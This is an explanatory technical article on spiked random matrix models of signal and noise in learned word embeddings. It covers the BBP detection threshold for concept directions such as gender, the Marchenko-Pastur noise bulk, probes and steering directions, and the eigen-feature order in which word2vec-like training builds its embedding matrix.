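# Spiked random matrix models of signal and noise in learned embeddings

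## What are the signal and the noise in an embedding matrix?

A spiked random matrix is the sum of a matrix of random numbers and a second matrix that contains only a few strong directions. Statisticians have used it since 2001 to model large tables of measurements and tell real patterns from accidental ones. Since 2025 researchers have applied the same model to the vectors that language models learn for words. A direction among those vectors can stand for a concept such as gender or verb tense, and the spiked model describes how strong that direction is relative to everything else in the vectors.

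### A table with one row per word

A language model represents each word as a list of d numbers, called the word's vector or embedding, so that it can do arithmetic on it. An embedding matrix is the table of all these lists, with one row for each of the V words in the vocabulary and d columns. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) uses V = 10,000 and d = 200. The numbers start out random, and training makes them useful.

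The simplest well-known way to train such a table is word2vec. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) gave it the form that most people now mean by the name. The program slides a window along a text and picks out pairs of words that occur near each other. It adjusts the two vectors in each pair to raise their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries and is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. The program also pairs words at random and lowers those inner products. If x is the inner product, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ˣ) for a true pair and log(1 + eˣ) for a random pair, and training lowers the average loss in many small steps. Words that occur near similar words end up with similar vectors.

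The finished table is therefore a compressed record of which words occur together, and for a close approximation of word2vec Karkada and colleagues proved which record it is. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of neighbouring word pairs in the corpus (the training text) that consist of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be the shares of the single words. In the simplest setting the co-occurrence target M* has the entries

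M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

An entry of M* is zero when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often and negative when they do so less often. It always lies between −2 and 2. The best table with d columns consists of the d leading eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Each of these eigen-features serves as one dimension of the embeddings. When the same group trained embeddings on Wikipedia, the first three eigen-features corresponded roughly to biography, government and geography.

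### Concept directions

None of these three is gender, and yet gender is in the table. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". Their vectors came from a recurrent network, an older type of language model, but word2vec vectors behave the same way. Moving the terms around gives

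king − queen ≈ man − woman.

The difference vector of a pair of words is the embedding of one word minus the embedding of the other. If many pairs that differ in gender have nearly the same difference vector, the direction those vectors share is a concept direction.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig tested the "≈" on 8,000 questions of the type "good is to better as rough is to what?", taking the word nearest to the computed point as the answer. With the best vectors, almost 40% of the answers were correct, whereas guessing succeeds in a small fraction of a percent of cases. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such figures depend heavily on the test. Embeddings from GloVe, a method related to word2vec, reached 75% on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one. Anyone who claims that a concept has a direction therefore has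 to measure how well the word pairs agree.

### From word pairs to a matrix

Stacking the difference vectors of N word pairs that differ in the same concept, such as gender, gives a matrix R with N rows and d columns. If the two words of every pair differed only in gender, and gender always corresponded to the same direction, every row would be a multiple of one vector and R would have rank one. If the difference vectors were unrelated to each other, they would point in many different directions, and no single direction would account for much of R.

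Singular values quantify the cases in between. For any direction in embedding space, we can project every row of R onto it and take the square root of the sum of the N squared projections. The largest singular value is the maximum of this quantity over all directions. Each later singular value is the maximum over directions orthogonal to those already found. The full list of singular values is the spectrum of R. A rank-one matrix has a single nonzero singular value, while unrelated rows produce a broad spectrum, with many singular values of comparable size.

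The N × N Gram matrix, G = RRᵀ, is often easier to handle. Its entry in row n and column m is the inner product of the n-th and m-th difference vectors, so it measures how far pairs n and m agree. The eigenvalues of G are the squares of the singular values of R.

In an invented example with two word pairs and two dimensions, the first dimension is gender and the second is social rank. "King" minus "queen" is (3, 1), and "man" minus "woman" is (3, −1). The Gram matrix of these two differences has 10 on its diagonal and 8 off it, so its eigenvalues are 18 and 2. The 18 comes from the gender difference the pairs share, and the 2 from their opposite differences in rank. If the second vector were instead (−1, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the first, both eigenvalues would be 10. The eigenvalues sum to 20 in both cases, so agreement between the pairs affects only how that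 total is divided.

### The spiked model

The spiked model turns this picture into a formula:

R = s·abᵀ + Ξ.

Here b is the concept direction, a unit vector in embedding space. The unit vector a has one entry for each word pair, which measures how strongly that pair expresses the concept, and s is the strength of the spike. The entries of the matrix Ξ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². If all pairs share a difference vector m, then s equals √N times the length of m, so the spike grows with the number of pairs.

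A low-rank signal may also contain several rank-one terms. Lee and colleagues list the days of the week among the concepts that some language models arrange in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced, the steps from each day to the next span a plane, and the matrix of these steps has two equal nonzero singular values instead of one.

Recognizing the spike requires knowing what Ξ looks like without it. Pure noise can produce surprisingly unequal eigenvalues. In *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, Johnstone (2001) drew a single 10 × 10 matrix of independent random numbers with variance one. Every true eigenvalue was 1 on the scale he used, but the eigenvalues he computed from the matrix ranged from 3.07 down to 0.003. Long random vectors are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to one another, and when there are many of them, their small accidental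 overlaps add up to directions that look preferred.

The Marchenko-Pastur law, which dates from 1967, says how wide the spread is. Let N and d both grow while their ratio γ = N/d stays fixed below 1. The eigenvalues of ΞΞᵀ/d then fill a continuous band, the bulk, between the edges

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)²,

and their density at a point λ inside the band is

√((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πσ²γλ).

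With 30 word pairs and 200 dimensions the band reaches from 0.38σ² to 1.92σ². The largest noise eigenvalue is about five times the smallest, and nothing but chance separates them. For the singular values of Ξ itself the edges are σ(√d − √N) and σ(√d + √N). If there are more pairs than dimensions, N − d eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are exactly zero and the rest again form a band. (Authors define γ in different ways, so a formula from one paper needs care in another.)

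An eigenvalue outside the band is an outlier, and the spike produces one only if it is strong enough. An outlier can be a signal, but it can also mean that the noise is less even than the formula assumes. Both possibilities arose in the data for which Johnstone devised the model, 162 recordings of one speech sound with 256 measurements each. Three eigenvalues of their covariance matrix stood far above the others. (A covariance matrix describes how measurements vary together; apart from scale and the subtraction of the mean, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix.) Johnstone proposed a "spiked" covariance in which a few directions have extra variance and all others have variance one. When he compared the recordings with this model, the fourth through twelfth eigenvalues were also too large for pure noise. He read this as a real departure from equal variances in the background.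 Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, describe a generalized spiked model that allows for uneven noise. They also note that the random numbers in the model often need not follow a bell curve, as long as they are independent and extreme values are rare enough.

Johnstone left open how large a spike has to be. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved a sharp threshold for complex-valued data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and conjectured the same threshold for real-valued data.

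The model for word pairs differs from Johnstone's covariance model in two details. First, in Johnstone's setting one subtracts the mean, and the spike is a direction in which the data vary. For word pairs, the mean difference vector is the quantity of interest, so one keeps it, and it forms the spike. Second, Karkada and colleagues write their model for the Gram matrix, as ΞΞᵀ + μaaᵀ. Multiplying out the formula for R gives this expression with μ = s², plus two cross terms that combine signal and noise. Both versions have a bulk and at most one outlier above it, but the outlier appears at a different signal strength in each.

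### Three kinds of noise

Ξ is random in the formula, but papers differ on what it represents in a trained embedding matrix.

The most literal candidate for the noise is the initial weights. Before training, every entry of the embedding matrix is an independent random number, so the assumptions of the Marchenko-Pastur law hold and it describes the matrix well. Training then adds structure, but some of the initial noise may remain, depending on how large the initial weights were. The theory of Karkada and colleagues takes the limit in which these weights shrink to zero, so this noise disappears.

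Sampling noise comes from the data. Johnstone and Paul describe a heartbeat trace as an average beat, plus a few typical ways of deviating from it, plus measurement error. For word embeddings, the measurements are counts from the corpus, which estimate how often words occur together in the language at large. A pair of words that appears four times has an uncertainty of about half its count. These errors go into M*, and longer training on the same text does not remove them. Training adds a second kind of noise because the program estimates the gradient, the direction of each training step, from a small batch of word pairs. That error is new at every step, and smaller steps average more of it away. In networks that learn from labelled examples, wrong labels also add noise.

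Difference vectors also contain irrelevant variation. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but "king" is also a common surname, and "queen" is also a rock band and a kind of bee. "Man" can mean mankind, a sense that "woman" lacks. These other meanings affect the contexts in which the words appear, which pulls each pair's difference vector away from the common direction. This variation is not random. Retraining from a different random start changes the initial noise, and training on another sample of the same kind of text changes the sampling noise, but the effects of these other meanings persist in both cases and become clearer with a larger corpus.

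Karkada and colleagues are referring to this third kind of noise when they mention noise from "extraneous eigen-features". To study difference vectors, they computed the embeddings directly from M* instead of training them, so initial weights and batches added no noise. The finite corpus was still a source of randomness. It held 2 billion words, with 32 neighbours counted for each, which gives an average of roughly 600 observations for each possible pair of the 10,000 words. Many pairs are rarer than this, but the sampling error is probably small for words as common as "man" and "woman".

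A formula for random numbers may fit because each word pair has many peculiarities, spread over many eigen-features and mostly unrelated to those of the next pair. Sums of many unrelated contributions often look random, whatever their origin. We can also treat the N pairs as a sample from all the pairs someone might have chosen, which makes the selection partly random. Neither argument guarantees the independence that the Marchenko-Pastur law requires, so we have to measure whether the law fits.

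The same variation in an embedding matrix can be signal for one concept and noise for another, depending on which word pairs are being studied. For verb pairs such as "went" and "going", Karkada and colleagues found that many of the eigen-features behind the spike were related to history and change over time. If "king" appears more often than "queen" in articles on medieval wars, the same eigen-features will also separate those two words, and in a study of gender that separation counts as noise.

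The model also treats any difference that the chosen pairs share as signal, whatever that difference means. Suppose that the male word is more frequent in most of the pairs, and that frequency affects the embeddings. The spike then includes the difference in frequency as well as gender. Adding more pairs of the same sort will average out peculiarities of individual pairs, such as "king" also being a surname and "queen" also meaning a bee, but it will strengthen the frequency part of the spike along with the gender part.

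## When does a concept direction become detectable?

In the model R = s·abᵀ + Ξ, with N word pairs, d dimensions and noise variance σ², the largest singular value leaves the bulk when s² exceeds the BBP threshold, σ²√(Nd). Below this threshold R still contains the spike, but for large matrices the top singular vector of R has no overlap with the concept direction b. The threshold applies to methods that use only the singular vectors to find b. A method that also uses the order of the words in each pair can find a weaker signal.

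### Where the threshold comes from

The derivation is shortest for a symmetric matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, add a spike θuuᵀ to a symmetric n × n noise matrix W, where u is a unit vector in a random direction. If w is an eigenvector of the sum and z is its eigenvalue, then

Ww + θ(u·w)u = zw.

Solving for w gives w = θ(u·w)(z − W)⁻¹u. Taking the inner product of both sides with u and dividing by u·w leaves an equation for z:

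Σₖ uₖ²/(z − λₖ) = 1/θ.

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of W, and uₖ is the component of u along the k-th eigenvector of W. Since u is random, each uₖ² is about 1/n, so the left side is close to the plain average of 1/(z − λₖ). We call this average g(z).

Above the bulk, g(z) increases as z decreases towards the edge. If the entries of W are independent (apart from the symmetry) and have variance σ², the eigenvalues fill the band from −2σ√n to 2σ√n. Their density falls to zero at each end like the square root of the distance to the edge, so g is still finite at the upper edge, where g(2σ√n) = 1/(σ√n). This is an upper limit on g above the band, so the equation g(z) = 1/θ has a solution there only if θ is larger than σ√n. That solution, z = θ + σ²n/θ, is the outlier.

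The threshold σ√n is half the bulk edge, so a spike can produce an outlier even when the noise stretches some directions more than the spike alone stretches u.

The expression for w also gives its overlap with u, which is 1/θ² divided by the average of 1/(z − λₖ)². For this noise matrix, the overlap is 1 − σ²n/θ². Squaring gives the eigenvalues nearest z much more weight, so this average grows without limit as z approaches the edge, and the overlap falls continuously to zero at the threshold.

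Below the threshold, the largest eigenvalue lies at the edge, next to many noise eigenvalues that are almost equal to it. The signal is still in the matrix. The overlaps of u with all n eigenvectors of the sum add up to 1, but u is spread over so many of them that each has a vanishing share, so the top two or three recover almost none of it.

### The threshold for word pairs

R is rectangular and has a different singular vector on each side, so the same steps give one equation for a and another for b. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, combine them into a single condition. For an eigenvalue λ of the Gram matrix RRᵀ it reads

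λ·g(λ)·h(λ) = 1/s²,

where g(λ) is now the average of 1/(λ − λₖ) over the N eigenvalues of ΞΞᵀ, and h(λ) is the same average over the d eigenvalues of ΞᵀΞ. The Marchenko-Pastur law puts the upper edge of the bulk at σ²(√N + √d)². At that point g equals 1/(σ²(N + √(Nd))) and h equals 1/(σ²(d + √(Nd))). Multiplying the three factors gives 1/(σ²√(Nd)), so a solution above the bulk exists only if s² > σ²√(Nd).

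When it exists, the outlier among the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix lies at

(s² + σ²N)(s² + σ²d)/s² = s² + σ²(N + d) + σ⁴Nd/s²,

and the overlaps of the top singular vectors with the truth are

overlap with b = (s⁴ − σ⁴Nd) / (s²(s² + σ²d)),

overlap with a = (s⁴ − σ⁴Nd) / (s²(s² + σ²N)).

The outlier always exceeds s², so it overstates the signal. Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *Re-examining low-rank adaptation for private LLM fine-tuning*, use the same formulas to correct for this. Their noise fits the model unusually well because the training method they study adds independent Gaussian noise to each gradient to protect the privacy of the training data.

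The same threshold holds for Johnstone's covariance model. In *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025) find that the two models have identical bulks and outliers when the noise entries are independent.

The threshold disappears for some kinds of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also analyze noise that is a random orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. That spectrum does not thin out at its edge, so every spike, however weak, produces an outlier.

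### Thirty word pairs in 200 dimensions

If N difference vectors share a mean m, then s² = N|m|², and the threshold becomes

|m|²/σ² > √(d/N).

With 30 pairs and 200 dimensions, the right side is 2.58 (this and the other figures for 30 pairs are the author's calculations). A typical noise vector has length σ√200, or about 14σ, while the shared difference m has length 1.6σ at the threshold, about 11% as long. No one could see such a small difference in one pair, but combining many pairs can reveal it because it stays the same while the noise varies.

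At twice the threshold, with |m|²/σ² = 5.16, the outlier is at 2.12 and the bulk edge is at 1.92, in units of σ²d. The overlap with b is 0.33, so the estimate is still 55 degrees from the true direction. The overlap with a is higher, at 0.63, because a has 30 unknown entries and b has 200.

The condition can also be written as a minimum number of pairs. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) states it this way for principal component analysis (PCA), which estimates directions from the top eigenvectors of a covariance matrix. In the notation for word pairs, the critical number is N = dσ⁴/|m|⁴. In 200 dimensions, a shared difference one tenth as long as the noise vector requires 50 pairs, and one half that length requires 800 (author's calculation), so the supply of word pairs quickly runs out as concepts get weaker.

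### What labels add

Reversing a pair, so that "queen" minus "king" replaces "king" minus "queen", flips the sign of one row of R and of the corresponding entry of a. The singular values and the estimate of b stay the same, so estimating b from the top singular vector does not use the order of the words in each pair. But whoever compiles a list of gender pairs normally knows which word is which, and can use that knowledge by averaging the rows.

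The average of N rows is m plus noise of variance σ²/N per entry. The squared length of that noise is about σ²d/N, so the overlap between the average and the concept direction is

|m|² / (|m|² + σ²d/N).

This expression is positive for any nonzero m, so it has no threshold. It follows from a calculation by Lelarge and Miolane (2019) in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*. They place data points around two opposite centres, U and −U, and compare what an analyst can learn with all, some or none of the labels identifying each point's centre. A difference vector whose order is unknown is a point without a label.

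The table gives both overlaps for 30 pairs in 200 dimensions, with the threshold in the second row. Its last column applies Lelarge and Miolane's accuracy formula to identifying the male word in a new pair. All entries are the author's own calculations and assume large-matrix behaviour.

| Squared length of m, in σ² | Length of m relative to a noise vector | Largest Gram eigenvalue, in σ²d | Overlap of top singular vector | Overlap of average | New pairs that the average puts in the right order |
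|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 8% | 1.92 | 0 | 0.16 | 68% |
| 2.58 | 11% | 1.92 | 0 | 0.28 | 80% |
| 5.16 | 16% | 2.12 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 93% |
| 10.33 | 23% | 2.80 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 99% |

At the threshold, where the top singular vector carries no information about b, the average already sorts four out of five new pairs correctly. Rearranging the formulas shows that, above the threshold, the overlap of the top singular vector equals that of the average multiplied by 1 − (σ²√(Nd)/s²)² (author's calculation). This factor is the fraction of the overlap that remains when the labels are ignored. It is 0 at the threshold, 3/4 when s² is twice its threshold value and 15/16 when s² is four times that value, so labels add little when the concept is strong.

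*Sparse PCA* (2024) cites a proof that, in the covariance model, no method without labels can reliably detect a spike below the threshold or estimate its direction b better than chance. The proof assumes that b is uniformly random, so methods that use further knowledge about b, for instance that most of its entries are zero, might still succeed. Lelarge and Miolane found that, below the threshold, the best method that uses both labelled and unlabelled points does hardly better than one that uses only the labelled points.

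A method can also need more data than the BBP threshold requires. Online PCA goes through the data once and adjusts its estimate after each example, which saves memory. *The Phase Transition in Online PCA Depends on n/d log(d), not n/d* (2026) shows that a standard version with a random start needs on the order of d log d examples, while ordinary PCA needs on the order of d.

Labeling errors make the average less accurate. If three of the 30 pairs are in the wrong order, the mean of the rows shrinks to 0.8m, and at twice the threshold the overlap of the average drops from 0.44 to 0.33. The top singular vector also has an overlap of 0.33, which reversals do not change, so it is the better estimate when more than three pairs are reversed (author's calculation).

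### Probes and difference-of-means directions

Researchers mostly use labeled examples to look for concepts in language models. They may train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on the model's internal vectors. They may also compute a difference-of-means direction, which is the average vector of the examples that have a property minus the average of those that lack it. The BBP threshold applies to neither method, so a probe can succeed where the spectrum has no outlier. A missing outlier is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned a concept.

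However, a probe can classify well even when its direction is inaccurate. In the example at the threshold, the average sorts 80% of new pairs correctly, although it makes an angle of 58 degrees with b. Perfect knowledge of b would raise the accuracy to 95%. The average may be good enough for classification, and Lelarge and Miolane prove that no classifier does better when all pairs are labelled and the noise is Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to interpret the direction or add it to a model's internal vectors to change the model's behaviour.

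A simple way to check the quality of such a direction is to split the pairs at random into two halves, average each half and take the cosine between the two averages. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, this cosine is close to the overlap of each half-sample average with b (author's calculation). With 15 pairs in each half, it would be about 0.16 at the threshold. The check does not distinguish gender from a difference in word frequency shared across the pairs.

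Steering adds a direction to a model's internal vectors, and in practice people compute that direction using either averages or principal components. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) examines an idealized case in which every difference vector equals the same vector. The mean recovers that vector exactly, but PCA of the differences often fails to. PCA usually subtracts the mean before finding the direction of greatest variance, which leaves only zeros when all the differences are equal. The BBP threshold does not explain this failure, because the example contains no noise. The top singular vector of the uncentered matrix R would give the direction exactly.

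### A spike in the Gram matrix

The Gram-matrix model of Karkada and colleagues, ΞΞᵀ + μaaᵀ, is a symmetric matrix plus a spike, so an outlier appears when μ exceeds the value of 1/g at the edge of the bulk. That value is σ²(N + √(Nd)). With 30 pairs and 200 dimensions, μ must exceed 107σ², while s² need only exceed 77σ². Setting μ = N|m|² would therefore raise the threshold for |m|²/σ² from 2.58 to 3.58.

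A decomposition that Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, apply to weight matrices explains the difference. Applied to R, it splits the noise into the part along b and the rest:

R = Ξ(I − bbᵀ) + (s·a + Ξb)bᵀ.

Each row of the first term is orthogonal to b and each row of the second is a multiple of b, so their cross terms vanish in RRᵀ. This leaves a noise Gram matrix plus a spike ttᵀ, where t = s·a + Ξb. The squared length of t is about s² + σ²N, because the noise along b adds to the signal. A spike of strength s² in R therefore corresponds to μ = s² + σ²N in the Gram matrix, and with this substitution the two thresholds agree.

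The only changes are the interpretation of μ and the direction of the spike, which shifts slightly from a to t. The decomposition gives μ = σ²N even when m is zero, so anyone who fits μ to real difference vectors has to subtract σ²N before interpreting the result as signal.

### Small samples

All these formulas describe the limit of large N and d, and N = 30 is not large. Karkada and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that asymptotic results hold at this size. In a finite matrix, the largest noise eigenvalue varies from sample to sample, so the sharp threshold becomes a gradual transition. For the covariance model, Baik and colleagues found that this transition occupies a range of spike strengths whose relative width shrinks like N^(−1/3), which is still about 0.3 for N = 30.

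Johnstone's 2001 paper gives the distribution of the largest eigenvalue for pure noise. With 30 pairs and 200 dimensions, this eigenvalue has a mean of about 1.84 in units of σ²d and a standard deviation of 0.08, and it exceeds 1.98 in one sample out of 20 (author's calculation). The bulk edge of 1.92 is therefore not a safe cut-off. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that, above the threshold, the outlier's fluctuations are Gaussian and shrink as the inverse square root of the matrix size, more slowly than those of the edge. At twice the threshold, the author's rough estimate of the outlier's standard deviation is 0.14 around the predicted 2.12, so the outlier from a real signal of that strength would fall below 1.98 in about one sample out of six.

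Dadsetan and Rudzicz handle the same problem with a margin, correcting a gradient matrix only if its largest singular value exceeds the theoretical noise edge by at least 2%. For the 30 word pairs, such a margin would put the threshold at an eigenvalue of 2.00.

### Uneven and heavy-tailed noise

If the noise variance differs between word pairs or between dimensions, the value σ²√(Nd) no longer applies, but the condition λ·g(λ)·h(λ) = 1/s² still holds, provided that the noise spectrum has a definite edge and the signal direction is unrelated to the noise. In an extreme example, the noise occupies only 100 of the 200 dimensions, with variance 2σ² in each, so the average variance is unchanged. The bulk edge moves up from 1.92 to 2.40, and the threshold for |m|²/σ² rises from 2.58 to 4.44 (author's calculation). The concept would be easy to see in the 100 noiseless dimensions alone, but the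 top singular vector misses it because the large noise pulls it towards the noisy dimensions. When the variances are known, dividing each dimension by its noise level first removes this problem.

Uneven noise can produce its own outliers. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi note that adding a spike leaves these outliers in place, and the spike's outlier appears alongside them. As a result, not every outlier corresponds to a concept.

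When there are several real signals, those of similar strength are hard to tell apart, even though a fixed number of spikes does not change the detection threshold in the large-matrix limit. In a *SuperPCA* (2026) experiment with two signals of nearly equal strength, the leading component estimated the stronger signal poorly, but the plane of the top two components contained it almost entirely. Similarly, if gender pairs also differ consistently in frequency, and that signal is about as strong as the gender signal, the top singular vector may be a mixture of both. The threshold itself rises when the number of spikes grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. Forner and colleagues show that, for equal spikes, the increase in the critical s² initially grows as the cube root of the ratio of the number of spikes to the smaller dimension of the matrix. In a square matrix, one spike per thousand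 dimensions raises the critical s² by roughly a quarter (author's calculation from their leading term).

Heavy-tailed noise interferes most with detection. The theorems assume that the singular values of the noise stay within a bounded band, but a single very large entry acts as a spike. In a 30 × 200 matrix, an entry above 8.8σ crosses the threshold, and Gaussian noise almost never produces one that large. If the chance of an entry larger than x falls off as x^(−p), the largest of the Nd entries is of order σ(Nd)^(1/p), while the threshold for s is σ(Nd)^(1/4). For p below 4, pure noise therefore produces outliers however large the matrix is, and they hide any concept of moderate strength (author's argument).

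One odd word pair can also produce an outlier if its difference vector contains an extra component of length 8.8σ that no other pair shares, even though the whole vector is only about 18% longer than the others (author's calculation). This is visible in the estimate of a, where the entry for that pair is near 1 and the rest are small. When all 30 pairs express a concept equally, every entry is about 0.18 in size.

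## In what order does training build an embedding matrix?

Training a close approximation of word2vec builds the embedding matrix one eigen-feature at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues. Karkada and colleagues derived this order after simplifying word2vec's loss and choosing a particular weighting of the word pairs. The result lets them study concept directions over the course of training by comparing finished models of different sizes.

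### From word2vec to matrix factorization

When the inner product x is near zero, the word2vec loss of a true pair, log(1 + e⁻ˣ), is approximately

log 2 − x/2 + x²/8,

and the loss of a random pair is the same with a plus sign in front of x/2. Karkada and colleagues train on this approximation. They call it quartic because x is itself a product of two weight vectors, so x² is of fourth order in the weights. It is accurate for moderate x. At x = 1 the approximate loss of a true pair is 0.318 and the exact loss is 0.313, but at x = 2 the values are 0.193 and 0.127 (author's calculation). Beyond x = 2 the two behave differently. The exact loss keeps falling, so word2vec always gains by pulling a true pair closer together, while the approximate loss has its minimum at x = 2 and then rises.

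The second change concerns how much each word pair counts. Words i and j come up as a true pair with frequency Pᵢⱼ and as a random pair with frequency PᵢPⱼ. If Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ are the weights that training gives to these two cases, the pair contributes

Ψ⁺Pᵢⱼ(x²/4 − x) + Ψ⁻PᵢPⱼ(x²/4 + x)

to the loss, apart from a constant and an overall factor of 2. Completing the square turns this into

¼Gᵢⱼ(x − M*ᵢⱼ)² + constant,

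where Gᵢⱼ = Ψ⁺Pᵢⱼ + Ψ⁻PᵢPⱼ and M*ᵢⱼ = (Ψ⁺Pᵢⱼ − Ψ⁻PᵢPⱼ) / ½Gᵢⱼ. Every inner product now has a target value, which is the corresponding entry of M*. When Ψ⁺ = Ψ⁻, the weights cancel, which leaves the simpler formula for M* used so far, the relative deviation of the pair's frequency from independence.

Gᵢⱼ is the price of missing the target for that pair. With enough dimensions the price would not matter, because every inner product could reach its target. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words most of them cannot, and the prices determine where the errors go. For arbitrary prices this problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Karkada and colleagues avoid it by setting Ψ⁺ = Ψ⁻ = 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), which makes every Gᵢⱼ equal to 1. If W is the embedding matrix, the loss is then

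¼‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant,

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squares of all entries. Training has become a plain factorization of M*.

This weighting keeps frequent words such as "the" from using up the model's capacity. Standard word2vec does something similar by skipping many occurrences of frequent words and by drawing the words for random pairs in proportion to their frequency to the power 3/4. Karkada and colleagues argue that their weighting approximates the combined effect of these two methods. The match is inexact because the second method treats the two words of a pair differently, while the theory requires symmetric weights.

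By the Eckart-Young theorem, the rank-d matrix closest to M* in squared error keeps only the d leading eigenvectors. A product WWᵀ cannot have negative eigenvalues, so it can use only eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. There are plenty of these, since 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* are non-negative on Wikipedia. In the best embedding matrix, column k is the k-th eigenvector multiplied by √λₖ, where λₖ is its eigenvalue. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every inner product unchanged, so a trained matrix will usually contain the eigen-features in rotated form. Computing the matrix's singular vectors recovers them.

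### Growth along a sigmoid

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps, the embedding matrix follows the equation

dW/dt = ½(M* − WWᵀ)W.

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, in units that absorb the constants. Let qₖ be the sum of the squares of all the words' coordinates along eigen-feature k, which Karkada and colleagues call the variance along that feature. In the simplest case, the initial matrix is already aligned with the eigen-features, so that each of the top d has a direction in embedding space to itself. The equation then splits into d separate ones:

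dqₖ/dt = qₖ(λₖ − qₖ).

The growth of an eigen-feature is proportional both to its present size and to the amount still missing. It begins exponentially, at rate λₖ, and levels off at λₖ. The full solution is the sigmoid

qₖ(t) = λₖ / (1 + (λₖ/q₀ − 1)e^(−λₖt)),

where q₀ is the initial value. The curve reaches half its final height after a time of about

τₖ = (1/λₖ) ln(λₖ/q₀).

Karkada and colleagues point out that Saxe and colleagues found the same curves in 2014 for two-layer linear networks. Those results needed assumptions about the data that do not hold for text.

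The eigenvalue λₖ affects τₖ far more through the factor 1/λₖ than through the logarithm. The table gives the values, calculated here from the formulas above, for three eigen-features that all start at q₀ = 0.0001.

| Eigenvalue | Time to half of final value | Time from 10% to 90% | Reduction in loss | Length of the column in W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
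| 0.1 | 69 | 44 | 0.0025 | 0.32 |

When the second eigen-feature reaches 90% of its final value, at t = 11.4, the third is still at 0.3% of its own. The loss therefore falls in steps with long plateaus between them. Late eigen-features are easy to overlook because they barely change the loss. As the last two columns of the table show, the third lowers the loss by only one ten-thousandth as much as the first, but its column in the embedding matrix is a tenth as long. The loss curve can therefore look flat while the word vectors change enough to affect the differences between them.

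### Starting from random weights

Real training starts from random weights, which are not aligned with the eigenvectors of M*. While the weights are small, WWᵀ is negligible next to M*, and the equation reduces to dW/dt = ½M*W. Each eigen-feature then grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue, so the one with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates the matrix, while the matrix is still tiny. Earlier work on linear networks called this silent alignment, because it happens before the loss has visibly changed.

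The second eigen-feature begins at a random angle to the first in embedding space, so part of it lies along the first one's direction. This overlap also grows for a while. Once the first eigen-feature has reached λ₁, the overlap's growth rate becomes proportional to λ₂ − λ₁, which is negative, so the overlap shrinks away and leaves the second eigen-feature perpendicular to the first. The third then settles at right angles to both, and the process continues until all d directions are occupied. Any further eigen-feature lies entirely in occupied directions and shrinks away, so gradient descent learns the top d.

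Karkada and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this derivation. They write the embeddings as a triangular matrix whose diagonal entries follow the sigmoids and whose off-diagonal entries measure the overlaps. They then drop the terms in which off-diagonal entries affect each other, solve the remaining equations, and check that the off-diagonal entries stay small in the solution. They conjecture that suitable bounds on the dropped terms would make the argument rigorous.

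The overlaps stay smaller when the eigenvalues are further apart. For two eigen-features with eigenvalues λᵢ > λⱼ, the largest squared overlap scales as the variance of the initial weights to the power (λᵢ − λⱼ)/λᵢ. If one eigenvalue is ten times the other, making the initial variance a million times smaller reduces the squared overlap by a factor of about 250,000. If they differ by 10%, the same change reduces it by a factor of only 4 (author's calculation).

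### Stopping early resembles a smaller model

If training stops after the first K sigmoids have levelled off and before the next one begins to rise, the embedding matrix contains eigen-features 1 to K at full size and almost nothing else. By the factorization result, a fully trained model with only K dimensions has the same matrix, apart from a rotation and some empty columns. Limiting the embedding dimension to K therefore has nearly the same effect as stopping training at this point. Early stopping limits the rank of the matrix rather than the size of the weights.

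The equivalence becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero, provided that eigenvalue K is strictly larger than eigenvalue K + 1. Smaller initial weights delay every eigen-feature, and the delays grow in proportion to ln(1/q₀). Each eigen-feature still takes about 4.4/λₖ to rise from 10% to 90%, whatever the initial weights. When time is measured in units of ln(1/q₀), the sigmoids therefore approach vertical steps, and every moment between two steps corresponds to one value of K.

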